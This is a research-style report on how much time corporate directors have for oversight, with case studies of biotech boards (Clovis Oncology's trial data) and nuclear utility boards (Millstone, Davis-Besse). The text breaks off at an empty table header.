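Agenda overload, the shortage of meeting time, affects even directors who have read everything. Shapira and colleagues describe "defensive agenda-setting", in which boards discuss a subject mainly so they can later prove they did. A required legal compliance report may then take time away from a distant but more serious risk. In one survey, 43 percent of respondents said their agendas contained far too many operational or backward-looking items.

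Eight interviews cannot show how common any of this is, especially since the researchers found the interviewees through personal referrals. Directors may also want to look diligent, so the researchers gave more weight to unflattering admissions, such as turning up without having read the papers.

Minutes avoid some of the weaknesses of interviews because companies write them for their own use. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained detailed board minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. About 67 percent of the issues the boards discussed involved supervising management. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on about 8 percent. They disagreed with the CEO on only 2.5 percent.

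These boards did at least one of these things in 63 percent of meetings, so they were not entirely passive. But management presented a single option on 99 percent of issues. Directors who see only one design for a plant, for example, can question its cost but may never learn that engineers preferred another. The low rate of disagreement could mean that directors deferred to the CEO, or that the CEO had dropped unpopular ideas before the meeting. Minutes can't show which explanation is right. Boards of companies with a large government shareholder may also work differently from boards of US companies.

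### Work between meetings

One objection to the argument about fixed capacity is that directors also work between meetings. They call each other, talk to executives and meet over dinner, and a company's count of meetings includes none of this. All eight interviewees told Shapira and colleagues that overloaded boards increasingly work this way. One said the members of one of her boards had met for dinner four times in two months.

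Shapira and colleagues reply that informal conversations can help directors prepare but cannot relieve the shortage of time on the formal agenda, because the board does not make decisions in them and still has to discuss the issue together. Nobody takes minutes of these conversations, which makes it harder for shareholders to find out later what directors knew. Informal work can also exclude people. The researchers cite a study in which directors who had pushed for governance reforms or asked tough questions were not invited to informal meetings.

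The reply is more convincing about accountability than about time. If two directors spend an hour with the chief engineer and resolve most of their questions, the board may need ten minutes for a subject that would have taken forty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have no figures on how often informal contact happens. Directors may well be working much more than the official records show, even if the full board has no more time for discussion.

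### Pay as a price for harder work

Directors' pay is another way to estimate their workload. If a job becomes harder or riskier, a company should have to pay more to fill it. Directors' pay rose sharply after the 2002 reforms, which fits this reasoning, but pay also reflects legal risk, prestige and the shortage of qualified candidates.

Pay has probably become a weaker sign of workload. Companies used to pay directors an annual retainer plus a fee for each meeting. Over the past decade, according to Shapira and colleagues, nearly all S&P 500 companies have moved to fixed retainers. A director's pay therefore no longer rises automatically when a crisis requires extra meetings.

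A director who works 100 hours a year for $112,745, the median pay in the S&P 1500 in 2004, earns $1,127 an hour. If a new committee duty adds 40 hours and the retainer stays the same, the rate drops to $805. The company could raise the retainer the following year, but until then the director has a financial reason to resist more meetings or spend less time on other board work. This matches the prediction of Faleye and colleagues that added committee work displaces advice.

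Meeting fees reward attendance rather than preparation, and directors could call unnecessary meetings to earn them. Higher pay adds capacity only if it leads directors to work longer or attracts people with more time, so a company that pays a famous executive twice as much may get no more hours.

### Which responses add capacity

Directors need time to learn about the company individually and time to discuss it together. Some of the usual responses to overload provide only one of these. The table lists a judgment on each response, based on the evidence above and the arguments of Shapira and colleagues.

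| Response | Time for directors to learn | Time for the full board to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| More or longer board meetings | Little change, and more papers to read | More, until directors tire |
| More independent directors | More for each, if they share committee work | Less for each, since more people want to speak |
| A new committee with existing directors | More on its subject, less on others | More only if the committee settles routine matters |
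| An experienced director kept off monitoring committees | More for advice, less for monitoring | No change |
| Shorter papers or AI summaries | More, if the summaries are reliable | Little change |
| Full-time directors | Much more | More, if most directors are full-time |
| Fewer duties imposed by regulators | More | More |

New committees mainly redistribute work among directors, and they can also keep information from reaching the full board. SolarWinds, a software company that supplied US government agencies, had assigned cybersecurity to a board committee. Shareholders who sued after hackers broke into its systems alleged that the committee did not raise the subject with the full board in the two years before the breach. The court accepted that committee members have discretion over what to pass on. A committee adds useful scrutiny only if its members have time for the subject and tell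 the other directors about serious problems.

Software could save directors many hours of reading and let them search for information that management has not selected for them. But Shapira and colleagues expect AI monitoring to produce a stream of warnings about possible misconduct. Directors who ignore a warning that later proves correct could be sued, so they might put more items on the agenda. A company could limit this by having staff investigate warnings first, although the board would then depend on the staff's judgment.

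Longer meetings are the most direct way to add discussion time. Shapira and colleagues object that directors are busy and lose concentration, and that a board that meets every two weeks could start running the company itself. These are good reasons not to double the number of meetings, but weaker reasons not to add one day a year on a subject that directors find hard to understand, especially if the company pays for the extra work.

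One interviewee in *Board Overload* proposed full-time professional directors in their 40s instead of retired CEOs. Shapira and colleagues worry that younger directors would lack the experience to set priorities. Full-time directors might also depend on the job for most of their income, which would make it harder to confront a CEO who can influence whether they keep it. Another idea in the paper is to keep a core board of eight to ten members and call in additional advisers on subjects such as cybersecurity. This would add expertise without adding permanent members, but the core board would still need time to hear the advice and decide what to do with it.

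Shapira and colleagues think the main solution has to come from outside the company. They want regulators to set requirements for what a company must achieve and stop specifying what its board must do. Courts would hold directors liable only for neglecting critical issues, and companies would disclose whether their lead independent director (the outsider who coordinates the independent directors) can set the agenda. They also want shareholders to have access to directors' relevant informal messages, so that boards with more freedom remain accountable.

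Removing duties would free directors' time whichever explanation for their overload is correct, but some duties are easier to replace than others. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions every month and penalize the company if they are too high, without asking who on the board reviewed them. If the danger is a rare explosion, the regulator may learn little about the risk from years of good results, and a penalty afterward comes too late for the people hurt in the explosion. A rule that makes directors discuss safety is therefore harder to replace, even though it takes time from other subjects.

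## Boards of biotech and other research-intensive firms

At a young biotech company with one experimental drug and no sales, a few scientific decisions can determine whether the company survives. Directors must judge how to test the drug, what the early results mean, whether to stop developing it, and how long the money will last.

### What the accounts leave out

Before a trial starts, the company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on a protocol, which sets out how the trial will run, how the company will analyze the data and what will count as success. Directors approve the spending but do not write the protocol. A poor design is expensive to correct. A trial with too few patients can miss a real benefit. Strict rules on who may take part can make the results clearer, but can also make patients so hard to find that the trial runs late.

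Interim data are hard to interpret because they come from few patients. If a new drug is no better than an existing one that shrinks tumors in 30 percent of patients, it still has an 11 percent chance of shrinking tumors in at least 45 percent of patients in a 20-patient trial. With 100 patients, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A company that ran small trials of ten such drugs should expect about one impressive result from luck alone. In many blinded trials, the company's board does not see the interim data, and an outside data monitoring committee reviews them and recommends continuing or stopping.

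Stopping a drug's development is hardest at a company with only one drug, because it can mean closing the company. The managers who present the data may lose their jobs, and directors can have their own interests in the decision. In *I move for joy*, an essay on biotech boards, the investor Kolchinsky (2026) describes venture funds that had no money left to invest. In a few cases, their representatives pushed for a sale or for less research because a new round of financing would have shrunk their funds' share of the company. A director from a partner company that licensed the drug may have the opposite bias and resist any move to other projects.

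All of these decisions depend on cash. Suppose a company has $90 million, spends $5 million a month and expects trial results in 15 months. Its money will last 18 months, so it has three months to spare. If slow enrollment delays the results by four months, it must cut other spending or raise money before it knows whether the drug works. Kolchinsky recommends opening every board meeting with one chart that combines the cash balance, the spending forecast and the expected dates of results. PwC's *Transforming healthcare*, a guide for directors of young biotech companies, advises them to review financial forecasts against key milestones.

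The accounts show the cash balance and the rate of spending, but little else that bears on these decisions. Two companies that each spend $60 million on a trial report the same cost, even if one drug shrinks tumors in half the patients and the other in none. Auditors can confirm that the company spent the money, but it is not their job to judge the drug.

### Clovis Oncology's response rate

Directors can also have the scientific data and still fail to act on them. Clovis Oncology, a US company with no products on the market, was developing a lung cancer drug called rociletinib. After the drug failed, shareholders sued the directors, and a Delaware judge allowed their main claim to proceed (Slights, 2019, *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*). At that stage, the judge had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true. The directors disputed important parts of the following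 account.

The trial's main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank meaningfully. Clovis had adopted a standard protocol under which, according to the shareholders, a response counted only if a second scan confirmed it. Management also counted responses seen on just one scan.

| Period | What the board saw | What Clovis or its managers said in public |
|---|---|---|
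| June to August 2014 | 58%, which management expected to improve with later scans | 58% |
| Fall 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, next to a competitor's confirmed 70% | A rate similar to the competitor's |
| November to December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60%, possibly less than 50% | 67% |
| April 2015 | 37% to 53%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal |
| October to November 2015 | 46%, labeled as partly unconfirmed | 60% |

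On November 16, 2015, Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34 percent. Its shares fell 70 percent, erasing more than $1 billion of market value, and it withdrew its application for approval the following May.

Besides the CEO, the nine-member board included a Harvard professor of medicine who had led many early trials, four people with careers in health care venture capital and two former heads of drug or biotech businesses. The board spent hours of its meetings on this drug. Slights found it reasonable to infer that such a board understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses.

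According to one report to the board, 80 percent of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed, which may help explain why nobody objected. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have confirmed responses and another 20 have responses on one scan only. The mixed rate is 60 percent, and if 16 of the 20 are later confirmed, the final rate will be 56 percent. A director who trusted the 80 percent figure could regard the difference as a technicality. But according to a later settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the confirmed rate behind the mid-2014 figure was only 40 percent.

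Objecting would also have made it harder for Clovis to raise money. The company raised $287 million in September 2014 and more than $316 million in July 2015, while it was publishing the higher rates. Personal greed is a less convincing explanation, because the three directors who sold shares kept at least 96 percent of their holdings, and Slights dismissed the claim that they had traded on inside knowledge.

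The directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results. Slights left that question for later. He also noted that the drug may not have worked, in which case no board could have saved it. A more skeptical board could still have kept investors from buying shares based on an inflated figure.

*Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes the Clovis claim as the first of its kind to survive a motion to dismiss since the Blue Bell ice cream ruling earlier that year. Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for a business risk that turns out badly, but are more willing to hold them liable for ignoring violations of rules that are critical to the company. The law therefore gives a biotech board a stronger reason to check that a trial follows its protocol than to ask whether the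 trial was a good idea.

### Investors, executives and scientists

Kolchinsky estimates that the biotech industry has about 2,000 companies with an average of eight directors each, compared with almost 11 at S&P 500 companies. He assumes that each director attends four five-hour board meetings a year and sits on two committees that each meet for eight hours a year, which comes to 36 hours before preparation and travel. These are round numbers based on an investor's experience rather than a survey.

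According to Archer (2025), in *Too Many Life Sciences Boards Are Shirking Responsibilities*, a new company's board usually consists of its first investors, colleagues of the founders, well-known scientists or doctors, and trusted allies. As the company approaches the market, it usually adds specialists in finance, sales, research or regulation. Archer, who recruits directors for a living, thinks that companies add specialists piecemeal and that some would be more useful as consultants.

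Scientific degrees are common on these boards, but counting them would overstate how many directors still do research or treat patients. The first five directors on the *Leadership* page of CRISPR Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, all hold an MD or a PhD, and two also have an MBA. At Clovis, two of the directors with careers in venture capital had PhDs.

Investors are the more distinctive group of outside directors. Kolchinsky argues that a director whose fund may invest again has to follow the company's data and competitors as part of their job at the fund. Other outside directors may not find the effort worthwhile, as in Harris and Raviv's model, but the fund pays its director to do this work because it needs to decide whether to buy more shares. Some funds also let the company use their analysts.

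Kolchinsky's own firm supplies such directors, so he has an interest in praising them, but he also acknowledges their conflicts of interest. An investor who hopes for a large share of the next financing has reason to be generous with executives' pay, so Kolchinsky would keep these directors off compensation committees. Stock exchange rules may classify them as independent once the company is public, although their funds own shares and may want to sell them. These directors may also hesitate to criticize managers, because managers who resent criticism can leave the fund out of a financing. Kolchinsky says this has happened to him more than once.

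Executives are another source of knowledge. Baysinger, Kosnik and Turk (1991) found lower R&D spending at companies with a larger share of outside directors, which fits the idea that insiders protect research. But the managers of a new company may be new to its industry. *Outside directors' industry‐specific experience and firms' liability of newness* (Kor and Misangyi, 2008) found that young companies whose top managers lacked industry experience tended to have outside directors who had managed businesses in the industry. At such companies, outsiders may know more about the business than insiders do, the reverse of what most board models assume. The study concerns who joins these boards and does not show that the experienced directors improved results.

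Location affects who is available to serve on a board. In *Entrepreneurial Access and Absorption of Knowledge Spillovers*, Audretsch and Lehmann (2006) studied 295 high-technology companies and found a strong link between board composition and closeness to research-intensive universities. They present academic directors and managers as a way to bring outside knowledge into a small company. A company with no academics on its board may not need them, or may just be far from a university.

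A drug can take a decade or more to develop, so many of the directors who approve a project will leave the board before its outcome is known. Sullivan & Cromwell's *2021 Corporate Governance Trends* (2021) reports that directors at the very largest US drug companies had served for an average of 6.4 years, and that these companies had added about six directors each in five years. At the next tier of companies, average service was eight years.

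### Whether scientists do board work or attract investors

A famous scientist can help a company by improving its decisions or by convincing investors that the science is good. Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2011), in *Conveying quality and value in emerging industries*, examined the second possibility using biotech companies that went public in two periods. In the earlier period, companies affiliated with a Nobel laureate raised $24 million more than others. In the later period, when the companies going public were more mature, there was no significant difference.

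Higgins and colleagues interpret the laureate as a signal that matters less once investors have better information. The premium might have lasted if laureates had improved companies' decisions in ways investors valued, although later investors may have been able to judge the results of those decisions directly. The researchers could not tell whether investors had become less uncertain about individual companies or about biotechnology as a whole. An affiliated laureate need not be a director, so the study is more about reputation than board work.

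Evidence that academics do real board work comes from larger companies in many industries. Francis, Hasan and Wu (2015), in *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*, found that companies with academic directors performed better, made better acquisitions, had more patents and citations, and made fewer unexplained adjustments to their profits. In a 2014 working paper, Francis and colleagues found academic directors at around 40 percent of S&P 1500 companies between 1998 and 2011.

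Professors without administrative jobs accounted for the link with performance. This result fits board work better than prestige as the explanation, because a university president has at least as much prestige as an ordinary professor but probably less time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Law Professors on Public Company Boards* (2020) summarizes research consistent with this, in which academics attended more meetings and served on more committees than other directors. Companies with academic directors had a 3.5 percent higher Tobin's Q and a 3 percent higher return on assets. But the academics had narrow business experience, and they tended to put scholarly rigor ahead of the company's performance.

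These findings are weaker evidence about scientists than they seem. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013), academics with business-related degrees had the most positive effects. The link with patents could also reflect reverse causation, since a company that does a lot of research has more reason to recruit a professor. Duchin and colleagues found no significant relationship between academic directors and financial performance.

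Professors therefore seem to do real work on boards, but the best evidence is about business scholars at large companies. The evidence on star scientists in biotech is about their effect on investors. Biotech companies most need to know whether having a biologist on the board leads to better decisions about trials, and neither set of evidence shows this.

### A director, a committee or an advisory board

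A company can bring in scientific knowledge by electing a scientist to the board, setting up a science and technology committee of directors, or appointing a scientific advisory board. An advisory board consists of outside experts who advise managers under contract. They have no vote on the company's affairs and don't owe shareholders the duties of a director. The times in the table are based on Kolchinsky's estimates and exclude preparation.

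| | Scientist as director | Science and technology committee | Scientific advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Everything the board receives, and the standing to ask for more | More detail, and longer discussions with research staff | Often detailed data, but usually chosen by management |
| Power | One vote on every board decision | Recommendations, plus whatever the board delegates | None |
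| Directors' time | About 36 hours a year for the scientist, much of it on other subjects | About 8 hours a year for each member | Little, unless directors attend |

A scientist who becomes a director must also deal with budgets, executive pay and lawsuits. Kolchinsky tells of a friend who considered leaving a biotech board because its committee work had nothing to do with his expertise in finance. The same could happen to a scientist. Archer's preference for consultants makes sense if a company needs help with only one question, but a consultant cannot vote to stop a trial or insist on an answer that management declines to give.

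Eight more hours of discussion about science would take 64 hours of directors' time on an eight-member board, but only 24 on a three-member committee. The other five directors would then depend on the committee to tell them bad news. Kolchinsky would put investors who may buy more shares on these committees, and even let them chair the meetings, because they already follow the data. This makes good use of their knowledge, but an investor about to help finance the company would find it awkward to say that the company's main result is weaker than it looks.

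The Clovis case shows why a committee's exact duties matter. The nominating and governance committee, which included the Harvard professor, helped choose directors and also had to oversee compliance with FDA requirements. The audit committee reviewed earnings announcements before publication. The response rate was a scientific figure that appeared in announcements to investors, so neither committee's duties clearly covered it. Slights accepted that Clovis had an oversight system, and the question was whether directors had ignored its warnings. A science committee with a written duty to compare every published trial result with the protocol would have made the difference harder to overlook.

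An advisory board can provide a wider range of expertise than eight directors could. A company might consult a statistician, a toxicologist and three cancer specialists, and replace them as its research changes. Managers may also speak more openly to advisers who cannot overrule them, as Adams and Ferreira's model of separate advisers and monitors would predict. But directors benefit little from this openness if the advice reaches only management. The board can reduce this problem by meeting the advisers without executives present and asking where they disagreed with the company's plan.

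Small companies can combine these approaches. One scientist on the board could attend advisory board meetings and explain the disagreements to the other directors. This would take much less time than a new committee, but the board would rely on one person's account.

### When the other directors defer

Directors may defer too readily to the one colleague who understands the science. Nili and Shapira (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, call this authority bias. They also expect specialists to be scarce, so a company may have to accept one who has little time or knows little about other subjects. In a 2023 draft, Shapira and Nili also warn of "board washing," in which a company advertises its directors' expertise to hide how it really behaves.

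*Motivations and Thinking Style*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes highly specialized directors who become passive outside their own field. A biologist could then say nothing about the company's cash, and a financier nothing about the trial, although the decision to continue depends on both.

A board gains less from adding a specialist if the other directors defer to that person on the science. Suppose a trial plan has a serious flaw, and each of eight generalist directors independently has a 10 percent chance of spotting it. The board then has a 57 percent chance of catching the flaw. Replacing one generalist with a specialist who has a 60 percent chance of spotting it raises the board's chance to 81 percent if the other seven keep looking, but only to 60 percent if they leave the science to the specialist.

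Having a second specialist instead of another generalist would raise the figure to 84 percent, even if everyone else deferred. But two cancer researchers who trained in the same field may miss the same problems, so a statistician might be a better choice for the second specialist.

Filling the board with specialists also has risks. Almandoz and Tilcsik, in *When experts become liabilities*, studied local US banks and argued that a high proportion of directors from the banking industry can harm decisions when the outcome is very uncertain, for example because the bank is growing fast. According to IESE Business School (2016), their data covered more than 1,300 banks over 17 years, and banks with boards dominated by experts were more likely to fail. Experts with similar careers may be too confident in the same assumptions and see less need to question one another.

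A biotech company faces at least as much uncertainty as a fast-growing bank. But while most experienced business people can follow a discussion of bank loans, a biotech board without specialists may have nobody who can question the data. The bank study is a reason to avoid a board whose members all have the same background, but it doesn't justify doing without specialists.

Boards can reduce deference to the specialist by consulting him or her before the results arrive. Directors could ask the specialist to explain in plain language what would count as success, and then record which results would lead them to stop. Any director could later compare the data with that standard. At Clovis, the rule would have been to count a response only if a second scan confirmed it. A director with no medical training could then have asked why a slide included the word "unconfirmed".

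A standard written before a drug trial works less well for unexpected results, which it may not cover. In 2014, Clovis's board saw reports that between 2.5 and 6.2 percent of patients had developed a severe form of a heart rhythm problem. A layperson cannot easily tell whether such a rate is acceptable in a drug for lung cancer. The board then needs a second opinion from a specialist who does not work for the company, and the company needs enough cash to wait for it.

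## Boards of companies that run nuclear power plants

Directors of a company that owns a nuclear reactor have to judge whether managers spend enough on maintenance, fix the faults they find and listen to employees who report problems. They may serve for a decade without learning how close the plant came to an accident. Many of these companies are electric utilities, so their directors also deal with power lines, customers' bills and negotiations over prices. An unsafe plant endangers the public, and it can also threaten the company's survival because a regulator can keep it shut for years.

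### The utility director's dilemma

In 1983, Graham Allison and Albert Carnesale set out the questions a utility director would face when deciding whether to order a reactor. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes them under the name "The Utility Director's Dilemma". A plant would cost $2 billion to $3 billion and take 12 to 14 years to build. Directors had to ask whether it would ever operate, whether delays would double its cost, and whether a future president, governor or regulator would oppose nuclear power. They also had to consider the chance that any of 200 nuclear plants around the world would have an accident as bad as the one at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979.

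A hypothetical accident rate shows why other companies' plants mattered so much. If each of the 200 plants had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in 13 years would be 23 percent. A director could do everything right and still see public opinion turn against nuclear power before the company's own plant had produced any electricity. The Chernobyl accident happened three years after Allison and Carnesale wrote.

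Directors could not rely on forecasts of demand. In 1974, the electricity industry expected peak demand to grow by 7.6 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew by 2.9 percent a year through 1983. Over ten years, the higher rate doubles demand, while the lower one raises it by a third. A board that ordered a plant based on the 1974 forecast could have ended up with a plant it didn't need.

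These questions are mainly about an investment and do not help a director judge how well managers run a finished plant, but the cost of building the plant also affects how a director makes that judgment. In 1988, electricity from the average nuclear plant of a large private utility cost 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 3.4 cents paid for the capital invested and only 0.8 cents for fuel. When a reactor stops, its owner saves the fuel but still has to pay for the capital and most of the staff, and usually has to buy power elsewhere. Stopping a reactor to investigate a doubtful weld is therefore expensive, and a manager whom the board judges by cost has a reason to delay it.

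### Research on utilities and plant safety

Also in 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, published a study of what kind of organization could run them safely. Osborn, Olson and colleagues (1983), in *Organizational Analysis and Safety for Utilities with Nuclear Power Plants*, argued that a reactor makes a utility a different kind of company as well as a larger one. Utilities with a tradition of conservative practices and careful budgeting suddenly had to manage many highly specialized employees. Osborn and colleagues described three styles of top management and predicted how each would perform:

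- Traditional managers rely on written policies and procedures. Their utilities should be efficient and comply well with rules, but produce lower-quality work and fewer new solutions.
- Modern managers promote a single set of values and let individuals use their judgment. Their utilities should be efficient but comply erratically.
- Federal managers negotiate between groups with different views. Their utilities should do better on quality and innovation but worse on compliance.

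If these predictions are right, a board that looks mainly at compliance will prefer traditional managers and may not notice what it is giving up. But Osborn and colleagues derived the predictions from research on other organizations and had not tested them on utilities. They also asked whether a long series of required technical changes, each meant to improve safety, could exceed a utility's ability to carry them out.

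After Three Mile Island, the NRC required nuclear plants to adopt new kinds of safety review. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) found that plants with relatively poor safety records tended to follow the new rules to the letter and continued to perform poorly, while plants with strong records tended to keep more autonomy and continued to perform well. A report showing full compliance can therefore give directors false comfort. More freedom would not necessarily improve a weak plant, however, since strong plants may have used their freedom well because they already had good staff.

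Osborn and Jackson (1988) used a utility's investment in nuclear generation and its earlier growth in earnings to explain differences in three measures of how safely its plants operated. The title of their paper, *Leaders, Riverboat Gamblers, or Purposeful Unintended Consequences in the Management of Complex, Dangerous Technologies*, names rival explanations for what executives do. Executives with a lot at stake might lead a serious effort on safety, or they might gamble with it when earnings disappoint. They might also harm safety unintentionally through sensible decisions made for other reasons, such as controlling costs.

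These explanations are hard to tell apart with financial data. If a utility has weak earnings and an unsafe plant, an executive may have taken a risk, or a badly built reactor may keep breaking down and reducing profits. Using earnings from earlier years only partly helps, because a bad reactor can cause trouble for decades. The two predictors also describe the company rather than its directors, so they cannot show whether a different board would have made the plants safer.

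Later research for the NRC includes *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, 1990) and a draft of *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992). Both connect how a plant is organized with indicators of its safety.

There is very little statistical evidence on nuclear boards. None of it establishes whether a board's size, independence or expertise affects the safety of a plant, and the large studies of boards often leave out utilities. With only 25 owners to compare, the correlation between a feature of the board and a measure of safety would have to reach about 0.4 before researchers could distinguish it from chance by the usual standard, and few features of boards are likely to matter that much. The measures of safety are also poor. Osborn and colleagues found flaws in all ten indicators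 they examined and recommended combining several.

In 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a review of research on corporate governance and safety. According to Shaw (2024), in *Corporate Governance for Safety*, the review concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that research has not yet established how good governance leads to good safety. Most of what is known about nuclear boards therefore comes from individual companies, especially ones that failed.

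### What the trustees of Northeast Utilities knew

Northeast Utilities, the largest electric utility in New England, ran five reactors, three of them at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Its directors were called trustees. MacAvoy and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, describe how managers adopted a low-cost strategy in the mid-1980s and kept to it for a decade despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public. They argue that the board did not restrain this strategy, even though a nuclear shutdown could destroy the value of the company's shares.

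On June 3, 1992, the NRC's top staff official wrote to each trustee to warn them about Millstone. He said the agency would continue to have reservations about the company's efforts to improve the plant until they showed results, and he asked for each trustee's personal support in solving the problems. The board and its Corporate Responsibility Committee both met on June 23 to discuss the letter.

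William Ellis, the company's chairman and CEO, replied to the NRC for the trustees. He said they had reviewed an earlier decision to add nearly $10 million a year to operating and maintenance budgets and about 200 people to the nuclear staff (Ellis 1992). They had also learned of a further increase that would approach $30 million a year at its peak and add about 250 people. Ellis said the trustees fully supported the effort and had asked managers for complete and timely information about its progress.

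Even at their peak, the two increases together were less than 2 percent of the 1992 revenue of one subsidiary, Connecticut Light and Power (1993). But the subsidiary's profit fell from $240.8 million to $206.7 million that year, and it named higher nuclear costs as a main reason. The trustees could therefore see the cost of improving Millstone in the accounts well before they could tell whether the plant was safer.

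The letter is some evidence against the claim that the board did not restrain management, because it shows trustees backing more spending on the plant. However, Ellis was trying to reassure a regulator, and he said that the trustees reviewed and supported management's plan, but not that they demanded a better one. Whether they checked the results over the next three years matters more.

In January 1996, a Northeast Utilities study concluded that the company's program for employees who raised safety concerns was ineffective. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted that the company's own studies had been reaching similar conclusions since 1991. Also in January 1996, the company completed a plan to reduce its nuclear workforce, less than four years after telling the NRC that it was adding hundreds of people.

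### How a refueling stop became a long shutdown

Millstone's first reactor shut down on November 4, 1995, for a planned refueling. That fall, investigators had identified possible violations in how the company refueled the reactor and cooled the pool that holds used fuel (NRC, 1998). The company's practices differed from its safety analysis report, which describes how the plant is designed and how it should operate. The NRC relies on this report when it licenses a plant.

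In January 1996, the NRC (1996) put all three reactors on its list of problem plants. One was already shut down, and the other two stopped early that year. The company then had to satisfy the NRC before restarting any of them. In August, the NRC (1996) required the company to hire independent engineers to verify its corrections. By May 1998, according to the NRC, the first reactor had been out of service for more than 29 months and the others for about 26.

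The company's own search for errors showed how poorly its records matched the plant. *Initial Results of Millstone 3 Recovery Activities* (Feigenbaum, 1996) reported that by June 25 the staff had found 1,187 documents with discrepancies at the third reactor alone, 597 of which the company had to resolve before a restart. The total had grown by 306 in 12 days, so neither managers nor trustees could have known its size when the shutdown began.

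Shareholders sued, and under a settlement described in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997), the insurers of Northeast Utilities' trustees and officers agreed to pay the company $25 million, less lawyers' fees. The company agreed to change its governance. It later admitted in federal court to 25 violations, some involving false qualifications for control room operators, and agreed to a penalty that AP's *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* called the largest in the history of the commercial nuclear industry. The company decided not to reopen the first reactor and eventually auctioned its power plants.

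### Why an expert on the board was not enough

Northeast Utilities' board had nuclear expertise. The company's proxy statement, *1996 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (1996), lists 11 nominees, two of whom had made their careers in the nuclear field. Gail de Planque, a former NRC commissioner, had joined the board only in 1995, but Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, had been a trustee since 1977. He led the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which, according to MIT News' *MIT Prof. Norman Rasmussen dies at 75*, was the first to apply a probabilistic approach to the risk of nuclear accidents.

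The other nominees included a newspaper publisher, a former college president, the head of a conservation group and several business executives. The CEO was the only employee among them. The full board met 12 times in 1995 and had no nuclear committee. Rasmussen chaired the Corporate Responsibility Committee, which met four times that year and reviewed policies of "broad social or community significance." De Planque was also one of its seven members, so both nuclear specialists sat on it.

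Rasmussen's specialty, risk analysis, may not have matched the problem. A risk analyst can estimate what will happen if a pump and its backup both fail, but needs accurate records to know how often they fail and whether the plant still matches its design. Running a plant and knowing when its managers are making excuses require skills other than risk analysis. The other trustees may also have relied on Rasmussen too much, as boards often do with a specialist.

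A larger problem was that the company's own inspectors did not pass on what the trustees needed to know. Feigenbaum, who had become the company's chief nuclear officer, reported that the quality assurance staff had concentrated on narrow procedural checks and had no history of getting serious issues to senior managers. A separate group of safety engineers found discrepancies but did not ask whether similar ones existed elsewhere. The investigators thought the outcome might have been the same even if the quality staff had seen the pattern, because the company gave them little chance to intervene. The NRC separately cited cases where plant managers had not responded to the quality staff.

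MacAvoy and Rosenthal emphasize incentives more than information. In their account, managers gained from lower costs, while shareholders, customers and the public would suffer most from a shutdown. Princeton University Press, which published their later book on the case, says that tying executives' pay to containing costs may have led them to take too much risk.

An invented example shows why a board could miss such a gamble. Suppose budget cuts save a utility $50 million a year but create a 5 percent annual chance of a shutdown that costs $1.5 billion. On average, the cuts lose $25 million a year. But the utility has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a shutdown, in which case the directors would see only higher profits and would probably pay the managers a bonus.

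The Millstone case is limited evidence against the board. It attracted attention because it ended badly, and other utilities may have cut costs in the same way without a shutdown. Some of the errors were in paperwork. Feigenbaum reported that the third reactor was new enough, and its original records good enough, to have prevented significant harm to the plant. But the NRC found that engineering failures had reduced the safety margins of some equipment, at times for long periods.

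The trustees changed how they worked, whatever their share of the blame. The April 1996 proxy statement lists no nuclear committee, but one existed by July. It appointed a team of advisers, chaired, the NRC later heard, by a retired vice admiral who had run another utility, Boston Edison. The committee no longer had to rely only on the company's managers to explain what had gone wrong. Its advisers set up a separate investigation, which blamed weak leadership, low standards and a habit of defending the status quo. Trustees and the committee's chair also attended at least one of the company's later meetings with the NRC.

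The company still needed new managers to repair the Millstone plant, so it brought in teams from other utilities. The board gave the Virginia Power executive who led the work on the second reactor the full authority of a company officer. He told Nuclear Engineering International that ineffective leadership was the root cause of the plant's problems.

### Davis-Besse

Six years after the Millstone shutdown, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the hot, pressurized water. The owner, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let the plant run several weeks past a deadline for inspecting the part. The reactor stayed shut for about two years after the discovery.

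In *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's safety body, attributes Davis-Besse and similar events to problems that built up over time, often because of the culture at the plant. The document describes the plant and its managers, so it does not establish what FirstEnergy's directors knew or should have known.

Davis-Besse is still a useful second test of what a board can do. At Millstone, the trustees had a written warning and could have followed up on it. Even when nobody has reported corrosion to them, directors can ask which inspections managers have postponed, who agreed to the delay and what condition the plant would be in if the managers were wrong. Asking these questions takes little technical knowledge, though directors need some to judge the answers.

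### Utility boards today

Current figures combine reactor owners with other utilities, including gas and water companies. Spencer Stuart's *2025 Utilities Sector Snapshot* (2025) describes the boards of the 31 utilities in the S&P 500.

| Measure | Utilities | All S&P 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
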